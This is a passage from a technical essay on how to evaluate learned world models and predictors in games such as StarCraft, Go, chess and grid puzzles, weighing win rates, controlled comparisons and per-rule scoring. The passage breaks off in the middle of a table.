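On this view, the proper test of a predictor is whether a program plays better with it, because a predictor exists to support decisions and only has to be right about whatever would change them. For example, a player deciding whether to build defences against air attack needs to know whether the opponent will have flying units. It hardly matters where each enemy worker stands, or whether the predictor would accept an illegal move that nobody will try.

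Proxy tasks require researchers to decide in advance how much each kind of error matters. Judging a predictor by play avoids this, because errors count only if they affect the result of the game. Play can also expose faults that other tests miss. For example, some code world models pass their tests but still lose games.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a precise form. Many planning methods repeatedly calculate how good a state is from how good the next states are:

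new value of s = average of [r + γ × v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is the current estimate of its value, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The average is over the actions a policy might take and their possible results. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answer with either model for every pairing of a policy with a value function.

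Suppose an enemy Shuttle is equally likely to drop a Reaver at the player's west base or east base, and the player's chance of winning afterwards is 0.4 in both cases. A model that always predicts the west base still gives the right average, 0.4, so its mistake doesn't affect this calculation. If the player moves some defenders and the chances become 0.2 in the west and 0.6 in the east, the true average is still 0.4, but the model gives 0.2.

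Each additional policy or value function can rule out more wrong models. Grimm and colleagues prove that a large enough set leaves only the true one. If a game has |S| states and |A| actions, and the rewards are known, then m independent policies and k independent value functions leave the possible models at most this many dimensions in which to vary:

|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

With 10 states and 3 actions, three policies and five value functions leave at most 10 × (30 − 15) = 150 dimensions in which the model can differ from the rules. Three policies and ten value functions leave none, so the model must match the rules exactly.

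*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to settings with hidden information and chance, which matters for a game with fog.

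These results are the best theoretical support for judging predictors by play, but the proofs require far more variety than a StarCraft program faces when it tries only to win against a handful of opponents. Such a program could have a high win rate even if its predictor had many of the rules wrong.

### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known program of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any points scored. The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and how the game will turn out.

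MuZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search. It tries many sequences of moves inside the model, averages the estimated outcomes along each branch and explores the better branches further. In training, it follows real games for five moves at a time, predicts the points, the outcome and the promising moves, and corrects its errors. This training doesn't require the hidden state to match the board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a simplified version of MuZero's training objective as a way to learn a value-equivalent model.

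Judged by play, MuZero's learned model of Go was as good as the game's rules. MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, an earlier program that uses the rules to work out each position in its search. It also kept up with AlphaZero when both programs had up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

MuZero's learned model does not fully replace the rules. The game supplies the legal moves in the current position, but MuZero does not check legality deeper in the search. It relies on having learned not to suggest moves that never occur in its games. If the search does try an illegal move, the model produces a next state anyway. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where MuZero has learned to keep predicting the same result.

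### What MuZero's model learns

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own way of playing, and were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

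MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves to which its policy network assigns high probability. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance, so the search began with no preference among actions. They also replaced MuZero's estimates of future value with random play inside the model, which made the test harder than normal use. The agents still played passably in pole balancing, though much worse than with a perfect model, and failed completely in the other two tasks. Besides saving time, the guidance therefore keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. Good play is evidence that the model is right about moves the program would normally search, and much weaker evidence that it is right about other moves.

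In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues found a more accurate model in board games. They added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board, and trained it together with MuZero on small-board Go and on Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The decoded boards were mostly right a few moves ahead and blurry after 20. They were also blurry after illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and after moves made past the end of the game. These results are harder to interpret because training the decoder encouraged the hidden state to preserve the board, which MuZero's original training did not do.

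Playing strength was a poor guide to these errors. Guei and colleagues trained Go models that placed different emphasis on the decoder. Those with the least emphasis misplaced stones in a ko, a position where a special rule forbids immediate recapture, yet one of them was the strongest player. Its weakly trained decoder may have caused the errors, but whatever the cause, nobody could have found them from the ratings.

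The search also hides errors by averaging. In Go, some of the model's estimates are too high and others too low, so averaging 15 or 30 successive estimates gives a much smaller error than using one. Averaging doesn't help when the estimates are all too high or all too low, and in Pong it made no significant difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, very large searches made play worse, possibly because the errors accumulated.

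### The defogger in a StarCraft bot

Synnaeve and colleagues also tested the defogger in play by connecting it to a strong handwritten bot, a program that plays full games of StarCraft. The bot normally treats hidden units as being where it last saw them. It played Zerg against six other bots, most of them former winners of StarCraft competitions, and won 61% of its games with normal vision.

The researchers then replaced the bot's information about hidden units with the defogger's predictions, without changing the bot's rules. They did this for building decisions (which units and structures to make), for tactics (where armies go and when they fight), or for both. As a control, they gave the bot the true current state. The table gives the percentage of games won.

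| Information about hidden units | Used for tactics | Used for building | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True current state | 57 | 66 | 72 |
| Defogger, present | 57 | 62 | 59 |
| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50 | 59 | 49 |

The best result with the defogger was 66%, when the bot used its 5-second predictions for building. The worst was 49%, when the bot used its 30-second predictions for both kinds of decision.

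Synnaeve and colleagues report 1,820 games per setting but no margins of error. If games are independent, a win rate p over n games has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for both 61% and 66%, and 1.6 points for the difference between them. The 5-point gain is about three standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. But if "setting" means a whole row of the table, the 66% comes from only about 607 games, and the gain is about 2.2 standard errors. The gain is also the best of nine results, so luck may have exaggerated it. The 12-point loss is at least five standard errors on either reading, so the evidence that the defogger can hurt this bot is stronger than the evidence that it can help.

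In the control, the bot had perfect information about the present, but its tactics did not improve and may even have got worse. A low score for tactics could therefore come from the bot itself, so it can't show that the predictions were bad. The bot's developers had tuned its rules to win with normal vision, and better information may have upset that tuning.

For building, the 5-second predictions were as useful as the true game state, even though about half of the defogger's predictions of hidden units are wrong. This is probably because building decisions depend on how many units of each type the enemy has, not where they are. Synnaeve and colleagues add that errors in these numbers tend to even out over time. In tactics, however, an estimate that is too low can send the army into battle, and one that is too high a moment later can make it retreat, so it takes losses for nothing.

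The poor results at 30 seconds are harder to interpret. The bot treated each prediction as a description of the present, so even a perfect forecast could have sent its army to a place the enemy had not yet reached. Synnaeve and colleagues did not run a control that gave the bot the true state from 30 seconds ahead, which would have separated this problem from errors in the forecast.

### A prediction before each decision

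The defogger cannot predict what a particular command would achieve. Zhang and colleagues trained StarWM, an action-conditioned predictor for StarCraft II, to do this over five seconds. In their StarWM-Agent, a language model proposes commands, StarWM predicts what the player will see if the program carries them out, and the language model then keeps or revises its proposal.

In one example, the language model proposed building a Supply Depot, which raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals while the player still had room for 18 more units of supply. The language model trained a worker instead.

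Zhang and colleagues tested the agent against three difficulty levels of the game's built-in opponent. With a 32-billion-parameter language model, the win rate rose from 20% to 50% at the Hard level, from 25% to 40% at Harder and from 20% to 50% at VeryHard. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, so a rise from 20% to 50% means 10 wins instead of 4. The standard error of each gain is between 14 and 15 points, so the 15-point gain at Harder could easily be chance, and the two 30-point gains are only about two standard errors.

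The three levels together give stronger evidence. The agent won 28 of 60 matches, while the language model alone won 13 of 60. The gain of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 8, so a real improvement is likely, but its size could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 41 points.

A real improvement may not come from the predictor, because the agent also gets a second chance to consider its commands. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues added the steps one at a time. They used a smaller language model, with 8 billion parameters, against the VeryHard opponent. All figures are percentages.

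| Version | Wins | Valid commands | Time blocked by the supply limit | Enemy army value destroyed, relative to own losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 0 | 25.3 | 58.7 | 12.3 |
| With a second look | 5 | 78.0 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| With a second look and an untrained predictor | 10 | 78.4 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| With a second look and StarWM | 20 | 82.1 | 5.5 | 20.0 |

The second look alone accounts for 93% of the improvement in valid commands and in time blocked by the supply limit. StarWM seems to matter more in combat, where the second look accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement.

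There are too few wins to show how much the predictor contributes. The first and last rows match the main results, so each row probably covers 20 matches, which makes the wins 0, 1, 2 and 4. If StarWM added nothing to the second look, a split of 4 to 1 or wider in StarWM's favour would still happen about 17% of the time. The untrained predictor did no better than copying the current observation on most of the offline measures, so its extra win may not have come from foresight. A useful further control would show the language model an unchanged copy of the current observation, labelled as a prediction.

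The agent also took an average of 11.6 seconds to make each decision, and the researchers paused the game during that time. Without the pause, the five seconds that StarWM predicts would have passed before the agent acted.

### Choosing by predicted consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues isolated the predictor more cleanly in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (November 2026). They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a language model suggested four actions, and a predictor described what would happen after each one. A critic, a network trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, then picked the best result. The researchers kept the language model and the critic fixed and changed only the source of these descriptions.

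| How the agent chose among its four suggestions | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Most frequent suggestion | 56.9 |
| Consequences from an untrained predictor | 61.7 |
| Consequences from the trained predictor | 66.4 |
| True consequences | 70.4 |

Each figure covers the same 274 tasks. The trained predictor scores 9.5 points higher than the most frequent suggestion (standard error 2.5), which is 70% of the gain available from true consequences. Unlike the StarWM comparison, this one uses the untrained and trained predictors in the same role in the same agent, and it includes many more trials. The 4.7-point difference between them is therefore better evidence that training the predictor helped, though Gao and colleagues give no standard error for it.

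Another control suggests that the remaining four-point difference came from an outdated list of available actions rather than from wrong predictions. The true consequences included a new list, while the predictor supplied only a description and left the old list in place. When Gao and colleagues combined the true description with the old list, the agent completed 65.3% of the tasks, about the same as with the predictor.

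Yet the predictor was exactly right for only 26% of new observations that revealed unseen objects, compared with 99.7% of those that followed from what the agent had already seen. A guess about what a cupboard contains can evidently be useful without being correct. The critic was also imprecise. In 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, it ranked the better one higher only 57% of the time, so it may miss differences between a good prediction and a perfect one.

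### What a win rate mixes together

The main objection to judging a predictor by play is that the result also depends on the planner and the opponent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show how much prediction accuracy and task performance can differ, even in the simple task of swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared the internal state each model predicted 30 steps ahead with the state it encoded from what actually happened, scoring a perfect match as 100%.

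| Model and input | Match after 30 steps (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 83.4 | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 99.9 | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and velocities | 94.4 | 195 |

TD-MPC2 did almost as well with very poor long-range predictions as with good ones. It also learns which actions tend to earn reward, which can make up for a bad model. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that learn this and planned with the predictor alone, the versions trained on images earned much less reward in two of the three tasks. LeWM has no such parts, and its accurate predictions over 30 steps were not enough to plan the whole swing. For a larger TD-MPC2 model, reward and predictive accuracy were essentially uncorrelated across 30 tasks (−0.11).

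These are control tasks with no opponent, but the problem applies equally to games, so a win rate alone is weak evidence about a predictor. Comparisons like those of Gao and colleagues answer much of the objection because they change only the predictor and include the truth for comparison. They can show that a predictor contains useful information, and how much of the available benefit it gives one particular agent.

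Game results can't show which rules a predictor has learned. Suppose a predictor wrongly treats the Robotics Support Bay as optional for building Reavers, but the bot using it prepares for Reavers the same way whether or not it expects a Support Bay. The mistake never changes a decision, so no number of games against any opponent will reveal it. This is harmless to someone who only wants that bot to win, but it becomes a problem when someone gives the same predictor to a different bot, perhaps one that tries to stop Reavers by destroying the Support Bay.

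Researchers could find out which rules a trial can test by giving the bot a perfect simulator and breaking one rule at a time. If the bot won just as often with the Support Bay rule broken, its win rate with a learned predictor would not be evidence that the predictor had learned that rule.

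## Has the predictor learned the rules or the players' habits?

Suppose that eight minutes into a game, the defogger predicts that a Protoss opponent has an unseen Cybernetics Core, the building that unlocks Dragoons. The rules imply the Core if the player has seen a Dragoon, but not if the player has seen only a Gateway. Even then, the prediction is very likely to be right, because nearly every Protoss player has a Core by that time. A correct prediction counts the same toward F1 in both cases. Synnaeve and colleagues trained and scored the defogger only on recordings of people playing, so its building score can't show whether it learned the rules or the players' habits.

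The published figures show that the model relies partly on habits. If we treat the average scores as simple counts, the recurrent model finds 10 more of every 100 building types than the baseline with perfect memory and the technology tree, so at least 10 of its correct predictions are buildings that neither memory nor the tree reveals. The model must mostly be inferring these from what players usually build, and its guesses are mostly right, since only about 4 of its 96 predictions are wrong. It is harder to show that the model also uses the rules.

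A rule and a habit give different predictions only when someone plays unusually. An opponent might build a Reaver so early that few players in the recordings have a Support Bay by then. The rules require a Support Bay for a Reaver, but a predictor that relies on elapsed time will fail to predict one. Another opponent might build only Gateways and Zealots for eight minutes, and the same predictor will predict a Core that doesn't exist. This error doesn't prove that it lacks the rule, since a Core was a reasonable guess when the predictor had seen little of the opponent. A good defogger needs both kinds of knowledge, so a test should check whether it follows the rule when the two conflict.

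### Changing the players, the actions or the rules

A predictor with no action inputs learns only the combined result of the players' policy, π, and the game's rules, T. Researchers can change π by testing the predictor on legal play that the players in the recordings would avoid. If the predictor takes actions as input, they can also choose the action themselves and compare its prediction with what the game does. They can also change T. A predictor that has learned T should stay accurate when the players or actions change, but its predictions should start to fail when an altered rule first takes effect.

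Testing a predictor on a game with an altered rule gives only weak evidence of whether it learned the rules or the players' habits. If the game no longer required a Support Bay for Reavers, a predictor that had learned the old rule and one that had learned only the habit would both keep predicting Support Bays. A predictor that has learned only habits also rates an odd but legal move about as unlikely as an illegal one. The test therefore also has to include unusual legal moves, which a predictor that has learned the rules should treat as possible.

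### Chess positions outside the training games

Chess offers a simple version of the test with unusual positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to choose a move from a written description of the board. The positions came from online games, but the correct answers came from Stockfish, a very strong chess program, so the habits in this data are Stockfish's. The researchers removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both require a pawn to have been promoted. They then tested the network on these positions and on others it could not have seen.

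| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Extra pieces, such as a third queen | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Starting position with shuffled pieces (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

Legality falls much less than move quality, which suggests that the network's knowledge of how pieces move is partly independent of how Stockfish uses them. The fall in the last column probably overstates the loss of strategy, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves and only one of them is Stockfish's first choice. In puzzles, where usually only one move is good, agreement was 70.5% on ordinary boards and 67.7% on boards with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops.

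The legality scores need a baseline too. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row but leaves the pawns in place, so moving the pawn from e2 to e4 is always a legal first move. A program that always played it would score 100%, more than the network's 96.5%. Some of the network's errors may come from habit, such as trying to move a knight from a square where another piece now stands. The boards full of knights are better evidence because habits learned from standard openings don't apply to them. But Black has only a king on those boards, so White is never in check and the rules about check hardly matter.

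Playing strength is less useful for telling whether a predictor has learned the rules or the players' habits. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a smaller network of the same kind was rated 2054 in ordinary fast chess and 1539 in Chess960, and concludes that the change was too great for its models. But a player who knew the rules perfectly could also lose 500 rating points in unfamiliar positions.

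### Forced detours

Vafa and colleagues changed π while the network was making its own choices. In their taxi experiment, the network drove one turn at a time towards a destination. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The trip was valid if the network then completed it using only streets that exist. They likewise replaced some of the moves chosen by the two versions of Othello-GPT with other legal moves. The table gives the share of valid trips or games.

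| Training data | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello: championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Othello: random legal games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Results from another version of the test suggest that one forced detour was usually enough to make the networks trained on purposeful play fail. In this version, each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, and 66% of trips were valid. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, and a trip of that length has a 68% chance (0.99³⁸) of having no detour. The network therefore completed about as many trips as would have had no detour.

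The kind of route a network trains on seems to matter more than the number of routes or the size of the network. The random-walk network was much larger than the shortest-path network and learned from 91 million routes rather than 2.9 million, so either difference might explain its success. But the network trained on routes with simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk network and learned from 31 million routes, and it did no better than the shortest-path network.

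The Othello comparison has no such control. The championship network learned from far fewer games, so the smaller amount of data may explain some of the gap. Training a network on equally few random games would show how much. The championship network's perfect score without detours may also be weak evidence, because if the network always starts from the same position and takes its top choice, it will play the same game every time.

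Still, the results agree with those of the compression and distinction tests, which the championship network also failed. They show that a network can make legal moves for a whole game without being able to identify the legal moves in positions its own play would not have reached.

Training on random play avoids much of the problem, because random games contain no strategy for the network to learn. This would hardly work in StarCraft, because a player who gave random commands would almost never gather the resources for a Robotics Support Bay, let alone build a Reaver. A StarCraft predictor has to learn from players who are trying to achieve something, so its training data will include their habits.

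### StarWM with known actions

StarWM, the StarCraft II predictor of Zhang and colleagues, receives the player's current observation and all the commands the player will give over the next five seconds. Its data come from 100 games that a handwritten program with 126 randomised openings played against the game's built-in opponent, all on one map and with both sides playing Terran. The data therefore reflect the habits of these two programs, not human players.

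In one published sample, the player has 280 minerals and an income of 2,575 a minute, or about 215 in five seconds. The commands include a Siege Tank, a Marine and a worker, which together cost 250. Arithmetic gives 280 + 215 − 250 = 245, and the player ends up with 230. Copying the current value gives 280. Zhang and colleagues divide the difference between the true and predicted values by their average, so the error is 50/255 = 0.20 for copying and 15/237.5 = 0.06 for the arithmetic.

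The next table shows the average errors over all test samples. Lower is better, and the last column shows StarWM's improvement over copying.

| Quantity | Copying | StarWM | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Gas | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Progress of production and construction (percentage points) | 24.81 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Positions of the player's own units and buildings | 8.37 | 3.46 | 0.59 |
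| Positions of visible enemy units and buildings | 16.13 | 18.09 | −0.12 |

StarWM is far better than copying on quantities that follow from the rules once the player's commands are known. For instance, a half-finished building progresses at a fixed rate whoever owns it. StarWM does worse than copying on enemy positions, which depend on commands it doesn't receive.

The position scores measure how much one would have to change the predicted map to get the real one. An algorithm pairs predicted units with real units of the same type, keeping the total distance between partners as small as possible. Each unit without a partner, predicted or real, adds 90.5 to the total, which is the length of the map's diagonal. The score is the total divided by the number of predicted and real units together. If two enemy Marines are in view and a predictor places both exactly but adds a third that isn't there,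 the score is 90.5/5 = 18.1, about the same as StarWM's average.

Inventing or missing an enemy is therefore penalized far more heavily than placing one a few steps away. To score well, StarWM has to predict which enemies will be in view five seconds later. One observation often doesn't contain enough information for that, because it doesn't include enemies still hidden in the fog, and StarWM's text input leaves out which way units are facing. Copying the observation amounts to predicting that the same enemies will still be there.

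Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that received the two previous observations. The error for enemy positions fell from 18.09 to 17.87, still worse than copying, while the progress error halved from 0.43 to 0.21. They suggest that better predictions of the enemy need a longer memory. A few more observations can help predict where a visible unit is heading, but not what has stayed hidden in the fog throughout.

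When the enemy is in view, StarWM can use the rules of combat. For enemies that it matched to real ones, its error in predicting health was 7.90 percentage points, against 9.15 for copying. Its predictions for areas hidden by fog depend more on players' habits, such as keeping defenders at home, which no rule requires. In one example, the player's units moved into an unseen area near the enemy's base, and StarWM predicted defenders that the real observation did not include.

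The good scores are less clear evidence that StarWM learned the rules from data, because its prompt already explains that minerals grow with income and fall with spending, and that progress depends on build time. But the prompt doesn't list prices or build times, and the same language model without the training did no better than copying on minerals or progress. Training must therefore have supplied much of the missing knowledge.

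The test games came from the same script as the training games, so they contain few commands that would have been unusual in training. StarWM was also tested on a larger map and against a weaker opponent, neither of which was in the training data. Its mineral error there was 0.28, against 0.66 for copying, and its progress error was 0.35, against 26.16 for copying. These gains don't depend on one map or one level of opponent, although the same script played these games too.

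Zhang and colleagues came closer to a test with chosen actions when they gave StarWM one early observation and varied the command. StarWM predicted a sensible result for each option: no command, training a worker, training a Marine, building a Factory and attacking. With no command, it predicted that minerals would rise from 310 to 375, close to the 373 expected from the income at that moment. This is the right kind of experiment, but it covers only one situation and only ordinary commands.

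Commands that the script avoids would be more informative. Suppose a player with 100 minerals orders a Siege Tank, which costs 150. The game refuses the order, and the player keeps the minerals. If the script orders tanks only when it can afford them, a predictor could get every recorded case right by learning that the order starts a tank and lowers minerals by 150, but it would be wrong about the refused order.

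### Worlds whose rules change

*AutumnBench* is a set of tests that changes the rules deliberately. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built it from 43 small grid worlds, such as simple arcade games and simulations of growing plants. A person or an AI model first explores a world with no goal and can restart it at will. One of three tasks follows:

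- Masked-frame prediction: choose from six options what a hidden part of the last picture contains.
- Change detection: interact with a world in which one rule changes at some point, and identify the first step that differs. Late answers get partial credit and early ones get none.
- Planning: bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Explorers choose their own actions, so nobody else's habits limit what they see, but they may still miss some rules. Warrier and colleagues measured the share of each world's rules that took effect at least once during exploration. The average was 92.5% for people and between 69.3% and 82.5% for the five language models in the main study. An agent that never saw a rule take effect had no chance to learn it, so a failure on that rule should be interpreted differently from a failure on one it saw many times.

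Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, scored 44.2% on masked frames, 19.8% on change detection and 55.8% on planning. The human reference scored 90.2% overall. Warrier and colleagues set this reference at the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts at each problem, to represent an engaged person rather than the average participant.

Random choices provide a baseline for these tests. Guessing is right one time in six on masked frames. In planning, random actions reached the goal about 40% of the time within 1,000 steps, so a score of 55.8% is weaker evidence of learned rules than it looks. In change detection, random actions triggered the altered rule 80% of the time, but an agent must also notice that something is wrong.

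The other reference is an agent that has each world's true program, yet it scored below the human reference on all three tasks. Some worlds involve chance, and the agent's planner searches only to a limited depth. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent hasn't learned the rules.

Warrier and colleagues also explain how a predictor that gives probabilities could detect a change. It would report one at the first step t where

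−log p(x_t | earlier observations and actions) > κ × H

The left side measures how surprising the new observation x_t is. H is the predictor's expected surprise, and κ is a threshold researchers tune. Scaling by H keeps the test from raising a false alarm every time something random happens. This works in AutumnBench because its worlds have no human opponents. In StarCraft, a legal but very rare attack could exceed the threshold just as easily as a changed rule.

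### Accepting unusual play and rejecting altered rules

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested both sides of this problem. Its system uses a language model to explore puzzle games that come without stated rules or goals. The system writes the rules it infers as a program, a kind of code world model. After each round of exploration, it checks these rules against every step recorded so far. Later it merges them into fewer, more general rules and translates most of these into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

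The researchers then froze the rules for two games and tested them on random play that reached new screens. In one game, buttons move coloured tiles. In the other, each click changes the colours of a pattern of cells.

| Test | Steps | Steps that the rules accept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tile game, new random play | 2,073 | 100 |
| Tile game, two altered layouts | 4,160 | 100 |
| Click game, new random play | 2,026 | 100 |
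| Click game, two altered click patterns | 4,031 | 0 |

The rules accepted everything the original mechanics could produce, even on altered layouts, and rejected every step under the altered mechanics. A model of the explorer's habits would probably have rejected some of the random play. But the altered mechanics were easy to detect. Each click changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, so a program that only counted changed cells would also have rejected every step. Changing a price or build time slightly would be a harder test.

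A third game shows how a rule can fit the recorded play and still be wrong. In this game, moving into a wall reduces energy, but the system had recorded such a collision on only two levels. Its original rules subtracted energy for collisions only on those levels. They matched every recorded step but accepted only 67% to 70% of valid steps on new screens. The merged rules subtracted energy for every collision and accepted more than 99%.

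Merging doesn't catch every such error. The system proved in Lean that a puzzle level with a budget of 18 was impossible, and calculated that winning would require at least 20. The true minimum was 19. The system had missed that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it as well as by moving over it. The level was still impossible, and the proof was valid for the rules the system had learned. The system corrected the rule only after the researchers told it that a win with less than 20 was possible.

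Finding the situation that exposes a wrong rule is hard even for an agent looking for it. Pan and colleagues put 21 different errors, one at a time, into a correct set of rules for two levels. Claude Opus 5.5 then had to find a step where the real game contradicted the faulty rules. It succeeded in 17 of 63 runs when given the rules and the recorded evidence, in 32 when given a list of the rules that a proof relied on, and in only 35 even when told which rule was wrong. A long record of play without contradictions is therefore weak evidence that a set of rules is correct.

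### Evidence that would settle the question

A predictor can learn some rules and only copy players' habits for others, so a researcher has to test each rule separately. Each test should include cases where the most likely habit gives the wrong answer.

The defogger's 3,297 test games may already include moments when a player has seen a Reaver but few Protoss opponents own a Support Bay yet. Researchers could find them by calculating how often Protoss players own the building at each minute. If the defogger predicts a Support Bay in nearly all of these cases, it isn't relying only on elapsed time. Researchers could also add a Reaver to an observation without changing anything else. The predicted probability of a Support Bay should then rise close to 1 at any minute and on any map, while adding a Dragoon instead should have a much smaller effect.

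The number of cases matters. If a predictor gets all n independent cases right, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A predictor that makes no mistakes in 30 cases could still have a failure rate of about 10%, and one that makes none in 300 could still have a rate of about 1%. Successive moments from one game are not independent, so the cases should come from different games. If the recordings contain too few cases, scripted players can produce more by following legal but unusual build orders.

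A failure is informative only if the training data included examples of the rule. If it did, a predictor that still misses the Support Bay whenever a Reaver appears unusually early has learned a habit. A predictor that passes may still have learned only that Reavers and Support Bays occur together, whoever is playing. To separate this association from the rule, researchers would have to stage a game in which a player watches an opponent take control of a Reaver with a Dark Archon. A predictor that had learned how players produce Reavers would not infer from that Reaver that the opponent has a Support Bay.

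## Do average scores hide rare rules?

The defogger finds about 92 of every 100 building types that opponents own. Suppose one of those 92 is a Robotics Support Bay. A version that never predicted a Support Bay would still find 91. Its recall would drop by 0.01, much less than the differences that chance in training seems to cause, so the average score can't show whether the defogger has learned this rule.

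If each test case depends on one rule, the average accuracy is

average = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where a₁ is the accuracy on cases that depend on rule 1, and w₁ is the share of such cases in the test. Getting a rule wrong every time can lower the average by no more than that rule's share.

Lift and changed-field scores remove the parts of a game that stay the same, but common changes still outweigh rare ones. Suppose a game has 200 piece moves and 5 tile rotations, each of which changes 8 cells. A predictor that gets every move right and every rotation wrong scores 1,600/1,640, or 97.6%, on changed cells.

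### Scoring each rule separately

MechEval, the test introduced in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, scores each rule separately. It uses ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, in which players must discover the rules and the goal themselves. Copying the previous picture as the prediction gets 98.8% of the cells right.

The researchers define a mechanic as a condition and the change that follows when it holds. A key press that moves a piece is one mechanic, and a step counter that shrinks each turn is another. They found the code for each mechanic in the programs of 20 public games. They then reran those programs on the actions from 279 recordings of people playing to identify which mechanics took effect at each step and which cells each one changed. Two other researchers checked four examples of every mechanic and confirmed the marked cells in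 93% of their judgments.

A predictor's score on a mechanic is the share of those changed cells that it predicts correctly. MechEval also counts exposures, meaning how many times the mechanic has already taken effect in the recording. If a_j is the average accuracy after j exposures, the learning curve area up to exposure k is

LCA@k = (a₀ + a₁ + … + a_k) / (k + 1)

A mechanic meets the criterion when this running average reaches 70% and stays there. A predictor that is wrong the first three times and right the next seven reaches 70% only on the tenth prediction, so a mechanic meets the criterion some time after its predictions become reliable.

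### How much experience WARC needs

The researchers also built WARC, a neural network with 35 million parameters that predicts the next picture from the last three pictures and actions. They trained it on recordings of other games and let it keep learning in the new game, with 20 small updates after every step. It always predicted the result of a step before learning from it.

| Predictor | LCA@10 (%) | LCA@100 (%) | Mechanics that never reach the criterion (%) |
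|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 53.1 | 73.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a general language model | 31.1 | 46.7 | 73.9 |
| WARC without training on other games | 16.4 | 36.8 | 75.8 |
| Retrieval | 24.7 | 34.4 | 85.5 |
| DreamerV3, an established world model | 22.2 | 27.1 | 98.6 |
| WARC without learning in the new game | 17.5 | 18.4 | 95.7 |

WARC needed 36 exposures to reach the criterion on half of the 69 mechanics, and only about one in five reached it within ten. After 100 exposures the share was 62%, and no competing model had reached half that share. A mechanic takes effect about 30 times in a typical recording, so the less common ones often have too few exposures in a recording for WARC to reach the criterion.

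The retrieval baseline has no trained parameters. For each cell, it finds earlier cells with the same immediate surroundings and the same type of action, and predicts the colour that most often came next. The mechanics on which it meets the criterion are mostly counters, such as a bar that shows the remaining steps. A predictor can evidently handle these by looking up past cases, so success on them is weak evidence of a learned rule.

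Giving every rule equal weight stops common rules from dominating the overall average, but the result still depends on which rules are on the list. Counters make up 21 of the 69 mechanics, so they carry nearly a third of the weight. The average also hides a wide spread. WARC's LCA@100 is 73.8%, yet almost a third of the mechanics never reach the criterion.

### Memorised cases and learned rules

WARC could score well by memorising what it has seen. To test whether it does, the researchers let it learn from the first level of one recording, stopped its updates, and had it predict other people's recordings of the same game. For mechanics in which a key or click directly changes an object, its accuracy rose with the number of exposures, even on moves and clicks absent from the first recording. On the second level, it did slightly worse with keys and much worse with clicks.

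They also sorted the cases within each recording by what was new about them:

| Type of action | What is new | LCA@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
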